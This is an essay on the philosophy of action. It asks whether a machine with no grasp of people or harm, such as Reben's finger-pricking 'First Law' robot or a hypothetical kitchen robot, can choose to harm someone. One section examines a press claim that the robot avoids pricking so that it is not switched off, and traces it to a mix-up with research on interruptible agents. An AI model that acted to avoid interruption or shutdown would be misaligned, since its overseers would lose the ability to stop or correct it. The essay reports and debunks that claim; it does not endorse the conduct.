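# Can a machine that does not understand people or harm choose to harm someone?

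## What it means to choose to harm someone

The philosophy of action studies how doing something differs from having something happen to you. Most of it concerns human beings, who act on what they want and believe, foresee some of the consequences, and hold one another responsible for the results. People also describe machines as acting, as when they say that a car decided to brake or a program chose a candidate. Whether such descriptions are accurate matters most when someone gets hurt.

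Suppose a woman called Ann puts her finger under a small robot arm with a needle at its tip. Sometimes the arm comes down and pricks her, and sometimes it stays still. An artist built a machine like this in 2016 and said that it decides whom to hurt. The arm contains no information about people or injury. If the needle comes down, did the machine choose to hurt Ann?

### Three readings of "the machine chose"

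Someone who says that the machine chose may mean only that a process inside the arm's controller determined whether it output "down" or "stay". This kind of process, which can be called "selection", doesn't imply a mind, since a coin-sorting machine also selects.

A speaker may instead mean that the machine selected "down" for a reason of its own, because something counted in favour of that option for the machine. This is choosing in the ordinary sense, and being unpredictable is not enough for it. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, imagines a computer with a built-in state that works like a desire. In a certain situation, there is an 80% chance that the computer suppresses this state and a 20% chance that the state drives its behaviour. Neither the designer nor the immediate surroundings determine which happens. O'Brien still finds it unclear whether the computer itself controls what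 it does, because it may be only a place where causal processes occur. A random draw in the arm's controller would raise the same doubt.

Having a reason of one's own also comes in degrees. O'Brien compares a cat with a hungry child. The cat stops stalking a pigeon when a dog comes near because it is afraid. The child stops reaching for an apple that belongs to her friend because she thinks taking it would be wrong, and she treats that as a reason to leave it. O'Brien tentatively counts both as intentional agents, although only the child recognises a reason as a reason.

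Finally, "the machine chose" may be an accusation, meaning that others may fairly blame or punish the machine for what it did. Deserving blame takes more than acting on a want. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, describes a moral agent roughly as an entity that can act from moral reasons and bear moral responsibility for its actions. On Semler's account, toddlers are not moral agents because they act but lack moral concepts. A toddler who bites her brother may well have chosen to bite him, but her parents do not hold her responsible as they would an adult.

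The word "choose" can mislead when a speaker has evidence only that a machine selected one option over another, but the audience hears an accusation. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects on this ground to loose talk of weapons that "choose their own targets", a phrase she takes from a philosopher who himself denies that such weapons bear moral responsibility. For Véliz, this matters in practice because if a machine is not a moral agent, somebody else has to take responsibility for what it does.

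### The standard theory of action

Most philosophers who try to say what makes an act intentional start from a theory that the American philosopher Donald Davidson put forward in a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). According to the theory, anyone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, moral principles and passing urges. A person can have a pro attitude towards an action without ever thinking it worth doing, as in Davidson's example of a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint. Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together the primary reason for the action.

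Davidson's other thesis is that the primary reason causes the action. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* shows why he needed it. Larry goes to a barber's shop that also sells cream soda. He wants both a haircut and a soda, and he knows he can get either there. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but he went for the haircut. Davidson's explanation is that Larry's desire for a haircut, together with his belief that he could get one there, caused him to go, and his desire for a soda did not.

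For an action to be intentional, the person's want and belief have to cause it in the right way, and philosophers have not agreed on exactly what that way is. Davidson himself gave the best-known example of the problem. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that letting go would achieve it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His want and his belief caused the movement, yet he did not let go intentionally. The same problem arises for harm in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, in which a nephew driving off to murder his uncle accidentally kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted the death and caused it, but it was still an accident. Some philosophers reply that the want must keep guiding the movement, so that the movement would change if circumstances changed.

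The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe proposed the main rival to the causal theory. She held that an agent who acts intentionally knows what she is doing without having to observe herself, and that this "practical knowledge" is part of what makes the action what it is.

Applying the standard theory to a machine first requires asking whether the machine has beliefs and desires at all. Some philosophers attribute these states to any system whose behavior can be predicted well by treating it as a rational agent, an approach Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Realists also require representations, which are internal states that carry information about the world and guide what the system does, and these must be of the right kind to count as beliefs or desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is far from obvious that artificial systems have such representations.

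### One event under several descriptions

Even if the arm has something like a want and a belief, the machine may not have chosen to hurt Ann, as another of Davidson's examples shows.

A man comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler to the fact that he is home. Davidson argues that the man did one thing, of which these are four descriptions. The man's desire to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, even though the two were the same event. A reason therefore explains an action only *under a description*, that is, as the agent conceives it. Davidson builds this into his definition of a reason by requiring the agent to believe that the action, under that description, has the property the agent favours.

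The same analysis applies to the arm, one description at a time.

- *Lowering the arm.* Let the controller contain a state that works like a want for the arm to be at its lower stop, and another that carries the information that running the motor will take it there. Under this description the movement has a primary reason, and one may say that the machine chose it.
- *Piercing the skin.* Because a finger lies in the way, lowering the arm is also piercing skin. For the machine to have chosen that, it would need some representation of a surface that will break, and something in it would have to favour the breaking. A force sensor might supply part of this. It would register resistance followed by a sudden give, which is also what a grape would produce.
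- *Hurting Ann.* Because the finger belongs to a person who can feel it, piercing the skin is also hurting Ann. To have chosen that, the machine would need to represent Ann as someone whom a needle can hurt. By hypothesis, it has no such representation.

Even if the machine chose to lower the arm, and lowering the arm was an act of hurting Ann, it does not follow that the machine chose to hurt Ann. Similarly, Oedipus chose to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, but he did not choose to marry his mother, because he did not know who she was.

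The result holds even if we count actions differently from Davidson, who treats turning on the light and alerting the prowler as one action. Some philosophers hold that they are two actions, one of which generates the other. On their view, hurting Ann would be a separate action, and an unintentional one. The result also holds without the causal theory. Anscombe has an example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a man who moves his arm up and down, thereby operates a pump, and thereby poisons the people in a house. If someone asked him why he was pumping water and he answered "I was not aware I was doing that", then for Anscombe he would not be pumping water intentionally. Despite their many disagreements, Davidson and Anscombe both hold that an act is intentional under some descriptions and not under others.

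Some machine might still choose to hurt someone, but anyone who claims this must show more than that the machine chose its movement. The arm still caused a real injury, just as the householder did alert the prowler.

### Harm as an end, a means, a side effect, or nothing at all

People who cause harm differ in how the harm figures in their thinking, and there are four cases to keep apart.

A jealous man who poisons his rival to make him suffer aims at the harm as an end. A terror bomber, in the standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, so the deaths are his means. A tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Their deaths contribute nothing to his plan, and he accepts them as a side effect. A cook puts peanuts in a sauce for a guest whose allergy nobody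 has mentioned. The cook never thinks of the harm, so it is an unrepresented outcome.

People intend both their ends and the means they choose to achieve them. The tactical bomber does not intend the deaths, but he chose his course expecting them, and others can ask him to defend his judgement that the target was worth the deaths. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. The cook has no such judgement to defend because she did not weigh any harm. She may still deserve blame for carelessness if she ought to have asked about allergies.

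One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that the action goes ahead but causes no harm. The poisoner has failed and may try again. The terror bomber must find another way to break the enemy's morale, while the tactical bomber has everything he wanted and is probably relieved. The cook has served an ordinary dinner. The arm resembles the cook in this respect, because it could operate in the same way if a sausage were under the needle instead of Ann's finger.

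If a machine with no representation of pain pushes a needle into someone's finger, it neither intends nor foresees the pain, however close the pain is to the piercing. A man who does the same can hardly plead that he intended only to pierce the skin and that the pain was a side effect, because the two are so close and he knows that needles hurt. The dispute in his case is whether he intended the pain or merely foresaw it. Philosophers who write on double effect have long worried about this kind of closeness. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a remark that some seemingly forbidden cases of harming are arguably not intentional harming, because the agent intends neither the harm nor anything causally very close to it.

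### Harm, understanding and awareness

On the most widely held account, to harm someone is to make her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Hanna (2016) defends this comparative account in *Harm*. It fits the simple case well, because Ann has a sore finger that she would not have if the arm had stayed up. It also explains why a vaccination can hurt without being harmful overall, since the patient is better off for having had it.

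The comparative account has difficulty with cases where something worse would otherwise have happened. If a second arm were set to stab Ann's finger unless the first one pricked it, the prick would leave her better off than she would otherwise have been. The account would then imply that the prick did not harm her, which seems wrong. The philosopher Adam Wingårdh raises a broader objection in his abstract, printed in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). He claims that in most standard cases of harm it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event nor true that she would not have been. Philosophers on both sides still agree that people suffer harm in ordinary cases, and pricking a finger that would otherwise have been left alone is an ordinary case.

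Whether Ann suffers harm depends on how things go for her, not on the inner workings of the arm. Véliz points out that hurricanes harm people too. But whether a system understands harm does depend on its inner workings. In a minimal sense, a system understands harm if it can represent people as beings that can be hurt and can use that representation in new situations. Semler discusses a related test for having any concept. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. By the same standard, a system that can represent a needle as hurting Ann should be able to represent a needle as hurting Ben, or a hot plate as hurting Ann. A rule that stops the motor when the pressure passes a threshold may keep Ann safe, but it fails this test. A pain detector would not be enough either, because a vaccination hurts but does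 good. The system would need some grasp of how a person fares with the needle and without it.

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding harm also requires feeling. Véliz argues that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having experienced pain. Her example is a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy groceries. She says the person's struggle is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason, because the robot has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. Semler argues that an entity could have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and achieve moral understanding without any feeling. People born unable to feel physical pain can learn what injures others and take care to avoid it, which counts somewhat against Véliz's view, at least in its strictest form. But they do feel fear and grief, so they are weak evidence about a being that feels nothing.

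"Awareness" can mean either access or experience. A system has *access* to information if it can use that information in reasoning, memory and control of behaviour. A being has *experience* if there is something it is like to be in its state. Semler illustrates the difference with the philosopher's zombie, an imaginary duplicate of a human being that has access without experience. It would scream and pull its hand back from a hot stove but feel no pain. Whether choosing requires experience or only access is disputed. If the arm's controller can use a sensor reading to plan its next movement, the machine has minimal access to the fact that something is under the needle, but the reading is no reason to think that the machine experiences anything.

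## The robot that sometimes pricks a finger

Ann is imaginary, but the machine is real. Alexander Reben, an artist and roboticist in Berkeley, California, built it in 2016 and named it the First Law, after the rule in Isaac Asimov's science fiction that a robot may not injure a human being. On his web page *The First Law*, Reben calls the machine the first robot to break that rule "autonomously and intentionally". His main reason is that he cannot predict what the robot will do.

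### The machine and its software

The robot is a black box with a small metal arm on top and a base no larger than a sheet of printer paper. As ScienceAlert describes it, a visitor puts a finger between a pair of brackets, and a sensor much like a laptop's trackpad registers it. The software then either brings the arm down to drive a sterile needle into the fingertip, just hard enough to draw blood, or leaves the finger alone. By the time Reben spoke to The Washington Post, whose article NDTV republished, the machine had pricked about half a dozen people. In WGBH's *A Robot That Harms* (2016), a radio reporter who was pricked later that summer describes how the arm swung past several times before the sting.

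Reben told the BBC, in a report that Citi FM republished, that the machine cost about $200 and took a few days to build. He had used the same arm design for an earlier robot that massaged people's scalps with a wire brush. Nothing in his descriptions suggests that the controller detects the difference between a brush that people enjoy and a needle that makes them bleed.

According to the Post, the software uses no machine learning but is more complex than a 50:50 coin flip. When the reporter asked how likely a visitor was to be stabbed, Reben answered, "I don't know the probability." He kept the machine simple on purpose. Dormehl quotes him in *An artist built a robot that stabs humans* as saying that nobody needs an advanced AI to run into interesting ethical issues.

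Reporters disagreed about whether the robot acts at random. WGBH's report calls its actions unpredictable but not random, and quotes Reben as saying that the robot "goes through an algorithm". Slashdot's *Autonomous Robot Intentionally Hurts People To Make Them Bleed*, a summary of a Fast Company article, says the pinpricks come "randomly". Futurism's *Scientists Created a Robot that Randomly, and Intentionally, Hurts People* uses the word in its headline, but the article repeats that the odds are not 50:50. *"First Law" Robot Acts Like A Prick*, a post on the blog Geeks Are Sexy, treats the robot's actions as random and asks whether a random action counts as a decision.

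Part of this disagreement is about what "random" means. A loaded die is random although its odds are uneven, and an algorithm can give results that look random to anyone watching. None of these reporters describes the code, so the robot may or may not contain a truly random element. Reben's argument doesn't depend on true randomness, only on his being unable to predict the outcome.

### The story that it avoids being switched off

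A WIRED UK article, *This robot chooses which human victims it wants to inflict pain on*, reported that the robot refrains from pricking when this will save it from being switched off. Mental Floss' *Finger-Pricking Robot Was Designed to Inflict Pain* repeated the claim. If this were true, it would matter a great deal, because the robot would be holding back for the sake of something like a goal.

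The story almost certainly comes from a mix-up. The WIRED UK article credits Reben with a research paper on reinforcement learning agents, systems that learn by trial and error to collect rewards. It quotes a passage from the paper about a human operator who presses a "big red" button to stop a harmful sequence of actions. That passage comes from the abstract of "Safely interruptible agents", a paper by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), not by Reben. MIRI reproduced the abstract in *New paper* (2016).

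The idea that the robot spares fingers to avoid being switched off may come from merging two passages in the BBC's report. One said that Reben had programmed the robot not to prick a finger every time it could. The other, under a separate heading, said that robots like his might make a "kill switch" useful, and mentioned DeepMind and Oxford University's work on one. Reben's own page does not mention switching off. The WIRED UK article also says that the robot *learned* to prevent interruptions, which a robot without machine learning could hardly have done. There is no good evidence that the robot spares anyone for a purpose of its own.

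### Reben's argument

On *The First Law*, Reben compares his robot with other dangerous devices. Set out in steps, his argument is:

1. A land mine always goes off when someone steps on it, so it makes no decision. A radar-operated gun is basically the same.
2. A drone has a human operator, so the operator makes the decision and the machine does not.
3. The First Law has no operator, and it sometimes leaves a finger alone, in a way that its creator cannot predict.
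4. Therefore the First Law decides whether to hurt someone.

He also says that someone who sticks a hand into a running blender has made the decision herself, and that the outcome is certain. A visitor to his robot puts her finger in willingly too, but she does not know whether the robot will prick it.

The conclusion follows only if a device counts as deciding whenever it has no operator and nobody can predict whether it will act. Reben does not defend this assumption, and a small change to his example makes it hard to believe.

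A land mine could be built with a random fuse, so that when someone steps on it, a circuit measures electrical noise and sets off the charge seven times out of ten. The mine would have no operator, and nobody could predict whom it would kill. By Reben's reasoning it would decide whom to kill, but its engineer would only have made an ordinary mine less reliable. A Slashdot commenter made a similar point about a gun triggered by a string across a walkway, which often fails to fire because nobody pulls the string hard enough. Ordinary mines also fail when damp gets in or a firing pin sticks, and it would be strange if making them carelessly enabled them to make decisions.

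The radar-operated gun raises the opposite problem. Reben groups it with the land mine, but it doesn't fire at everything. The Post describes naval guns that shoot at flying intruders which fit a pre-programmed description. If a gull flies past and does not fit the description, the gun does not fire, so its behaviour depends on features of the target in a way the random mine's does not. Responding to those features is still a long way from having a reason, but it is closer to that than noise in a circuit is. A test that classes the erratic mine as a decider and the discriminating gun as a mere tripwire is probably based on the wrong feature.

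Reben could accept that the random mine decides, and say that he uses "decide" to mean only "select". His robot does decide in that sense, but selecting is no reason to say that it harms people "intentionally". Dormehl objects that the robot isn't breaking Asimov's rule, because nobody taught it the rule. He compares it with Apple Maps, which once directed iPhone users across an airport taxiway in Fairbanks, Alaska, without trying to hurt them.

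### A program that is fixed but hard to predict

A small program shows where this kind of unpredictability can come from. It isn't Reben's code, but it would produce the behaviour he describes.

The program stores a two-digit number. The builder types in the first one, which programmers call the seed. Whenever a finger arrives, the program multiplies the stored number by 21, adds 17, and keeps the last two digits of the result as its new number. If the new number is below 30, the arm comes down, and otherwise it stays up. In symbols, with *x* for the stored number:

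*x*(next) = (21 × *x* + 17) mod 100, and the arm pricks if *x*(next) < 30.

Numbers like these are called pseudo-random because they look irregular but come from a fixed rule. Suppose the seed is 42. For the first visitor, the program computes 42 × 21 + 17 = 899 and keeps 99, so the arm stays up. For the second, it computes 99 × 21 + 17 = 2,096 and keeps 96, so the arm stays up again. The results for the first eight visitors are below.

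| Visitor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (Ann) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 99 | 96 | 33 | 10 | 27 | 84 | 81 | 18 |
| Arm | stays | stays | stays | pricks | pricks | stays | stays | pricks |

Anyone with the rule and the seed could have written out this table the day before. The rule runs through all hundred two-digit numbers before it repeats, so the arm will prick exactly thirty of the first hundred visitors, and the seed fixes which thirty. Ann knows none of this. If somebody tells her only that the arm pricks thirty visitors in every hundred, her best estimate of her chance of being pricked is 30%.

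Now suppose Ben knows the rule but not the seed. He watches the other visitors and checks all hundred possible seeds against what happens to them. After five visitors, nine seeds still fit. After eight, only seed 42 fits, and from then on Ben can predict every result.

The robot has worked the same way throughout. A builder who did the sums could always predict what it would do, Ben could after the eighth visitor, and Ann still can't. Calling it unpredictable therefore describes what an observer knows. Unpredictability can't make the robot a decider, because Ben's arithmetic would then have ended its decisions, either altogether or for Ben but not for Ann, and neither makes sense.

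In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) describes a similar machine, a computer whose instructions include the equivalent of throwing a die. He notes that people sometimes say such a machine has free will, though he would not use the phrase himself. He adds that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because basing its choices on the digits of pi would produce a similar effect. Those digits never change, so a machine that relied on them would have no more freedom than the toy program.

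If the arm took its numbers from a truly random source, such as radioactive decay, then on the usual understanding of quantum physics nobody could predict the result, because no earlier fact would settle it. But the decay of an atom would not give the robot a reason to prick Ann. The robot would be in the same position as O'Brien's computer, whose behaviour also depends partly on chance.

Being predictable does not rule out choice, either. When a toddler runs towards a busy road, anyone who knows her father can predict that he will grab her, but he still chooses to. The philosopher Christian List also holds that unpredictability is the wrong test for choice.

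### Picking, choosing and drawing lots

People often take one thing rather than another without having a reason to prefer it. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this "picking" in a 1977 paper, "Picking and Choosing". As Sunstein explains their distinction in *Picking vs. Choosing*, we choose when differences in our preferences determine which option we take, and we pick when our preferences are symmetrical. Sunstein thinks that people often pick, in grocery stores and even in voting booths.

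In a later essay, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a bowl of candies that all look the same. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. If choosing means choosing for a reason, you cannot choose between the candies, though you will still end up with one. She quotes the philosopher Leibniz, who held that where things are "absolutely indifferent there can be no choice".

The political theorist Peter Stone has studied how you end up with one candy. Human actions always have causes, and those causes are usually also reasons. When reasons don't single out one option, Stone writes in *The Concept of Picking* (2011), a person has to fall back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. For example, your hand might go to the nearest candy. *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone, 2014) lists picking as one of four ways to decide in such cases, along with randomizing, deferring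 and judging. A lottery is a way of randomizing in which people use a device, such as a coin or a drum of numbered balls, to select an option.

A lottery is useful because it ignores every fact about the people in it. If a school draws lots for its last place, the head teacher cannot favour a friend's child, or even a child who lives next door to the school. The toy program also ignores facts about its visitors. It pricked Ann because the number 10 came up while she was sitting there, and it would have pricked anyone else who had sat down fourth. If Reben's software is anything like this, the WIRED UK headline's claim that the robot chooses its victims is misleading, because nothing about the victims makes any difference.

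The robot does not seem even to pick between "down" and "stay". Someone who picks a candy from a bowl has preferences. She wants a candy, and she is indifferent between this one and that one because she would be equally happy with either. As far as anyone has shown, the robot has no preferences about where its needle goes, so it is no more indifferent than a tossed coin is between heads and tails. In Stone's account, a person who runs out of reasons falls back on some process that settles the matter for her, and the robot is more like that process than like the person.

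An engineer could build a robot for which this is less clear. Suppose its controller contained a state that worked like a desire for the arm to touch either its upper or its lower stop, with no preference between them. One might then say that the robot picks the lower stop, but it would still be picking a position for its arm, not an injury to Ann.

### People also decide by tossing coins

Reben has a good reply, which is that people also leave decisions to chance, and we still say they decided. For example, a couple who toss a coin to choose between two restaurants have decided where to eat.

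It is sometimes clever to be unpredictable. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, gives the example of a footballer taking a penalty. If the kicker reasons that he should aim left, the goalkeeper may follow the same reasoning and dive that way. In the standard game-theoretic treatment, the only stable arrangement is for both to choose left or right at random, with equal probability. Icard also notes that humans and other organisms often seem to behave randomly, and that engineers improve some programs by adding noise to them. So randomness can be part of how an intelligent agent decides, and Reben may fairly ask why it should count against his robot.

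The robot's randomness does not rule out choice, but it also does not give the robot the kind of reason the penalty kicker has for acting randomly. The kicker wants to score and knows that the goalkeeper is trying to guess his shot, so he leaves the direction to chance. He chose to randomize, even though he did not choose to shoot left rather than right. Icard describes someone who makes her action depend on a random device as giving up some of her authority over what she does, which requires that she had that authority to begin with.

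Whether it makes sense to leave a choice to chance depends on what the chooser values. Suppose someone puts a value of 2 on the arm coming down and 5 on its staying up. If she leaves it to a device that brings the arm down 30% of the time, she can expect 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1, which is less than the 5 she would get by keeping the arm up. A weighted average of two values can't exceed the higher one, so on the standard theory of rational decision she gains nothing by using the device, and she loses nothing only if she values the two results equally. Icard argues that there are exceptions, such as when a random device helps an agent with limited memory. But every version of the argument starts from an agent for whom some results are better than others, and Reben's robot doesn't value any result over another.

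With the First Law, Reben chose to let a program determine which visitors would bleed. He wanted the results to be unpredictable because he hoped to make people confront the idea of harmful robots, and a robot that never hurt anyone would not have served that purpose. This is hardly an accusation, since his visitors agreed to take part and the injuries were tiny. Reben told the Post that he had programmed the robot and that people could easily hold him responsible. He was more worried about harm from systems built by many people and companies, where it is harder to say who is responsible.

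Unlike the robot, a person who lets chance decide can also refuse to act on the result. Suppose a man tosses a coin to decide whether to punch a stranger, gets heads and throws the punch. He could have walked away after seeing the coin, so the stranger can rightly complain that the man chose to hit him. In the toy program, a number below 30 starts the motor and nothing can intervene. A builder might add a second routine that reviews each result before the arm moves. The robot would be no closer to choosing if that routine just made another random draw. It might be a little closer if the routine cancelled the prick because of something about the visitor, but its unpredictability would not be the reason.

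### Weapons that "select" their targets

The First Law is troubling even if the robot decides nothing. Reben chose to build it and switch it on, but nobody, human or machine, chose Ann in particular to be injured. The same gap between activating a machine and choosing whom it injures is central to the international debate about autonomous weapons, where officials have settled on the verb "select".

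The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, describes them as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a stored target profile, a general description of what it should hit. The user does not choose the specific target and may not know what it is.

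Governments are negotiating over similar wording in Geneva under a United Nations treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 2025 negotiating draft described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The expert group's mandate runs to the end of 2026, and a review conference is due to consider its work in November. As of early October 2026, the definition is still being negotiated and has no legal force of its own.

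Saying that a weapon "selects" in this sense credits it with no more than a coin-sorting machine can do. "Identify" need not mean much more, since a barcode reader can identify a tin of soup. The important part of the wording is that no human made the selection.

This is why the official wording classifies weapons so differently from Reben. He excludes the land mine because it always goes off. By the Red Cross's criterion, a mine is at least a borderline autonomous weapon because the person who laid it does not know who will step on it. A radar-operated gun that fires without waiting for an operator is a clear case, and adding a random fuse to either weapon would not change its classification.

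The wording becomes misleading when people replace "select" with "choose", as in the phrase Véliz objects to. If an autonomous weapon destroys a bus, saying it selected the bus means only that the bus matched the profile and nobody intervened. An investigator who starts from that description will want to know who wrote the profile, who switched the weapon on, and why no one was in a position to stop it.

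## A robot that tidies a kitchen, and the thermostat

Reben's robot has no goal, so the next step is to add one. A goal here is a condition that a system acts to bring about when it is absent, using different means in different situations. The philosopher Philip Pettit explains agency with the example of a simple robot that sets objects upright on a table. A household version might move around a kitchen and put whatever is on the floor into a bin.

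Suppose a spoon lies by the stove. The robot rolls over to it, picks it up and drops it in the bin. If a chair is in the way, the robot goes around it, and if the spoon slips from the gripper, the robot picks it up again. It can do all this without information about what spoons are for or who dropped this one.

### Pettit's conditions for agency

For Pettit, an agent pursues goals according to representations it forms of its surroundings. It needs them because it has to be flexible. To clear the floor in many different situations, the robot must register what is particular about each one. Its sensors must change something inside it, and that changed state must then shape its movements throughout.

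Pettit also requires this pattern to hold when the situation or the agent itself changes. The robot should still clear the floor if the spoon lies in another corner, if its battery runs low, or if one of its wheels wears down. But an agent only has to be reliable under normal conditions, so the robot can still qualify if, in poor light, it misjudges where a cup is or knocks the cup over while trying to lift it.

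Two machines that could look just like the kitchen robot do not count. One is a puppet that a person steers by remote control. That person sees the spoon and wants the floor clear, so the goal and the representations are hers. The other is a robot that runs on a look-up table, a list that pairs every possible series of sensor readings with a movement. Even if the sensors had only ten possible readings and took one a second, a table covering a single minute would need 10⁶⁰ entries for the full-length series alone. The main objection, though, is that whoever wrote the table worked out every response beforehand, and the robot only finds the right line. If someone deleted the line for a spoon beside the stove, the robot would stop there, because it has no general state, such as "object by the stove", to guide it.

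Pettit also distinguishes personal from non-personal agents. Personal agents, such as adult humans, can speak for themselves, make commitments to others, and answer for breaking them. The kitchen robot is at most a non-personal agent, like a cat, so calling it an agent does not imply that anyone could fairly blame it.

### Three checks on the finger-pricking arm

Pettit's conditions suggest some simple experiments on Reben's robot, in which we change the situation and see whether the arm's behaviour changes to match.

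| Check | Result that suggests a fixed routine | Result that suggests a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Move the finger as the arm descends | The needle lands where the finger was | The arm changes course and follows the finger |
| Block the arm with a ruler | The motor pushes, then the program carries on as if the arm had arrived | The arm backs off and comes down another way |
| Put a sausage on the sensor | The arm runs its usual program | The arm tries to pierce the sausage, by whatever route is open |

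If the arm followed Ann's finger, its controller would have to hold up-to-date information about where the finger was. If the arm found a way round the ruler, that would be evidence that the controller was guiding the needle towards a result, not just running a motor for half a second. Reben's robot would probably fail both checks, because it has a single touch sensor and a program that either brings the arm down or doesn't.

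A machine's response to a fooled sensor is harder to interpret. A mistake does not count against agency, since a woman who swats at a shadow she takes for a wasp is still acting. But a false alarm is evidence of a representation only if the mistaken state goes on to guide varied behaviour. If the kitchen robot repeatedly tried to pick up a spoon painted on a floor tile, first from one side and then from the other, that would be good evidence that a representation was guiding it. A mousetrap also goes off when a pencil touches it, but nothing the trap does afterwards depends on a representation of a mouse.

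If the arm treated the sausage exactly like a finger, it would have no state that distinguished people from meat. If it instead passed every check and also ignored sausages because a second sensor detected pulses, it would have the goal of piercing things with a pulse. That goal would be alarming, but a pulse detector gives no information about whether being pierced makes anyone worse off.

### The robot takes hold of a child's hand

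Suppose a toddler is sitting on the kitchen floor with her hand flat on the tiles. The robot's camera detects her hand as a small object, the gripper closes on it, and the robot heads for the bin. She screams and pulls. The controller detects slipping, as it would with a wet spoon, and tightens the grip. When she gets free and crawls under the table, the robot goes after her hand.

The robot is acting for a goal. It grabs the hand because the hand is on the floor, and it tightens its grip because otherwise the object would not reach the bin. On Pettit's account, the robot chose to pick up the object, and even chose to grip harder in order to keep hold of it.

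The robot did not choose to hurt the child. Her pain is not the robot's end, since her hand would satisfy the goal just as well if it were numb. Nor is the pain a means, because it doesn't help bring the hand nearer the bin. The robot also didn't foresee the pain and accept it as a side effect, because it has no representation of pain or of a child. It would tug in the same way at a rubber glove full of sand that had snagged on a table leg.

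However, having a goal makes the kitchen robot more dangerous than Reben's. A toddler can escape Reben's robot, which follows a fixed routine, by pulling her finger away. The kitchen robot compensates for whatever gets in its way, including her struggling. Its persistence would look like malice to her parents, because a person who kept squeezing a screaming child's hand would know he was hurting her.

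If the robot can't choose to hurt the child, it can't choose to spare her either. An engineer could fix the fault by making the camera ignore anything the colour of skin. That wouldn't make the robot any kinder, because it would leave her hand alone only because of its colour, and would leave a peach on the floor for the same reason.

### Dennett and the intentional stance

Not everyone accepts that the kitchen robot has goals and representations at all. People who do accept it give quite different reasons.

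Daniel Dennett's reason is that we can predict what the robot will do by treating it as a rational agent that wants a clear floor and believes there is a spoon behind the door, without knowing how its motors run. He calls this taking the intentional stance, in contrast to the physical stance, in which we predict what a thing will do from its physics. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's view that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system.

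By Dennett's standard, we can't attribute any desire we like to the robot, because different desires predict different behavior. If it wanted to hurt the child, we would expect it to go for her even when she was sitting on a chair, and to leave the spoons alone while she was in the room. If it wants a clear floor, we would expect it to ignore her until she puts a hand on the floor. The robot does ignore her until then, so we should credit it with wanting a clear floor and not with malice.

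Dennett is often criticised for making agency depend on how an observer looks at a system. List avoids this by arguing that success with the intentional stance can be evidence that a system is an agent without being what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive, but the ability doesn't consist in having the licence. How good the evidence is depends on the range of situations it comes from. Someone who had watched the robot for a year in a flat without children might predict its behaviour there perfectly and still have no idea what it would do to a toddler.

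### The thermostat's three beliefs

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", ascribed beliefs and wants to even simpler machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that doing so is sometimes correct, and sometimes necessary to express what we know about a machine's state. His simplest example was a thermostat.

The thermostat turns the heating off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heating as it is. McCarthy credits it with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK, and with the goal that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about anything else, such as who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heating is on.

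He admitted that nobody needs this to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. But he distinguished a *legitimate* ascription, which expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, from a *useful* one, which helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. Mental vocabulary was useful with his own central heating because it gave him a list of faults to check. When it grew too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold, or whether the furnace thermostat was wrong about the water. Both thermostats turned out to be right, but a stuck valve had prevented a controller from shutting off the hot water.

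McCarthy set limits on ascribing beliefs to machines. He preferred the smallest set of beliefs that would account for what a machine does, so he ascribed none to stones. Complexity didn't matter much to him. He thought it was hard to ascribe beliefs to a car, even though a car is far more complicated than a thermostat. He also didn't think the thermostat understands the concept "too cold", which is our label for one of its states.

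By these standards, the kitchen robot can believe that there is an object on the floor and have the goal that there should not be. Adding a belief that the child is in pain would explain nothing more about what the robot does, so McCarthy's preference for economy rules it out. The robot can believe that a hand-shaped object is on the floor, much as the thermostat believes the room is too cold, without having a concept of a hand.

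He also defined a machine's output as deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. Seizing the hand may meet this definition, because a robot with the goal of leaving things where they lie would not have done it. But the intention we would have to change is about the floor, because the robot has no intention about the child.

### Searle's objection

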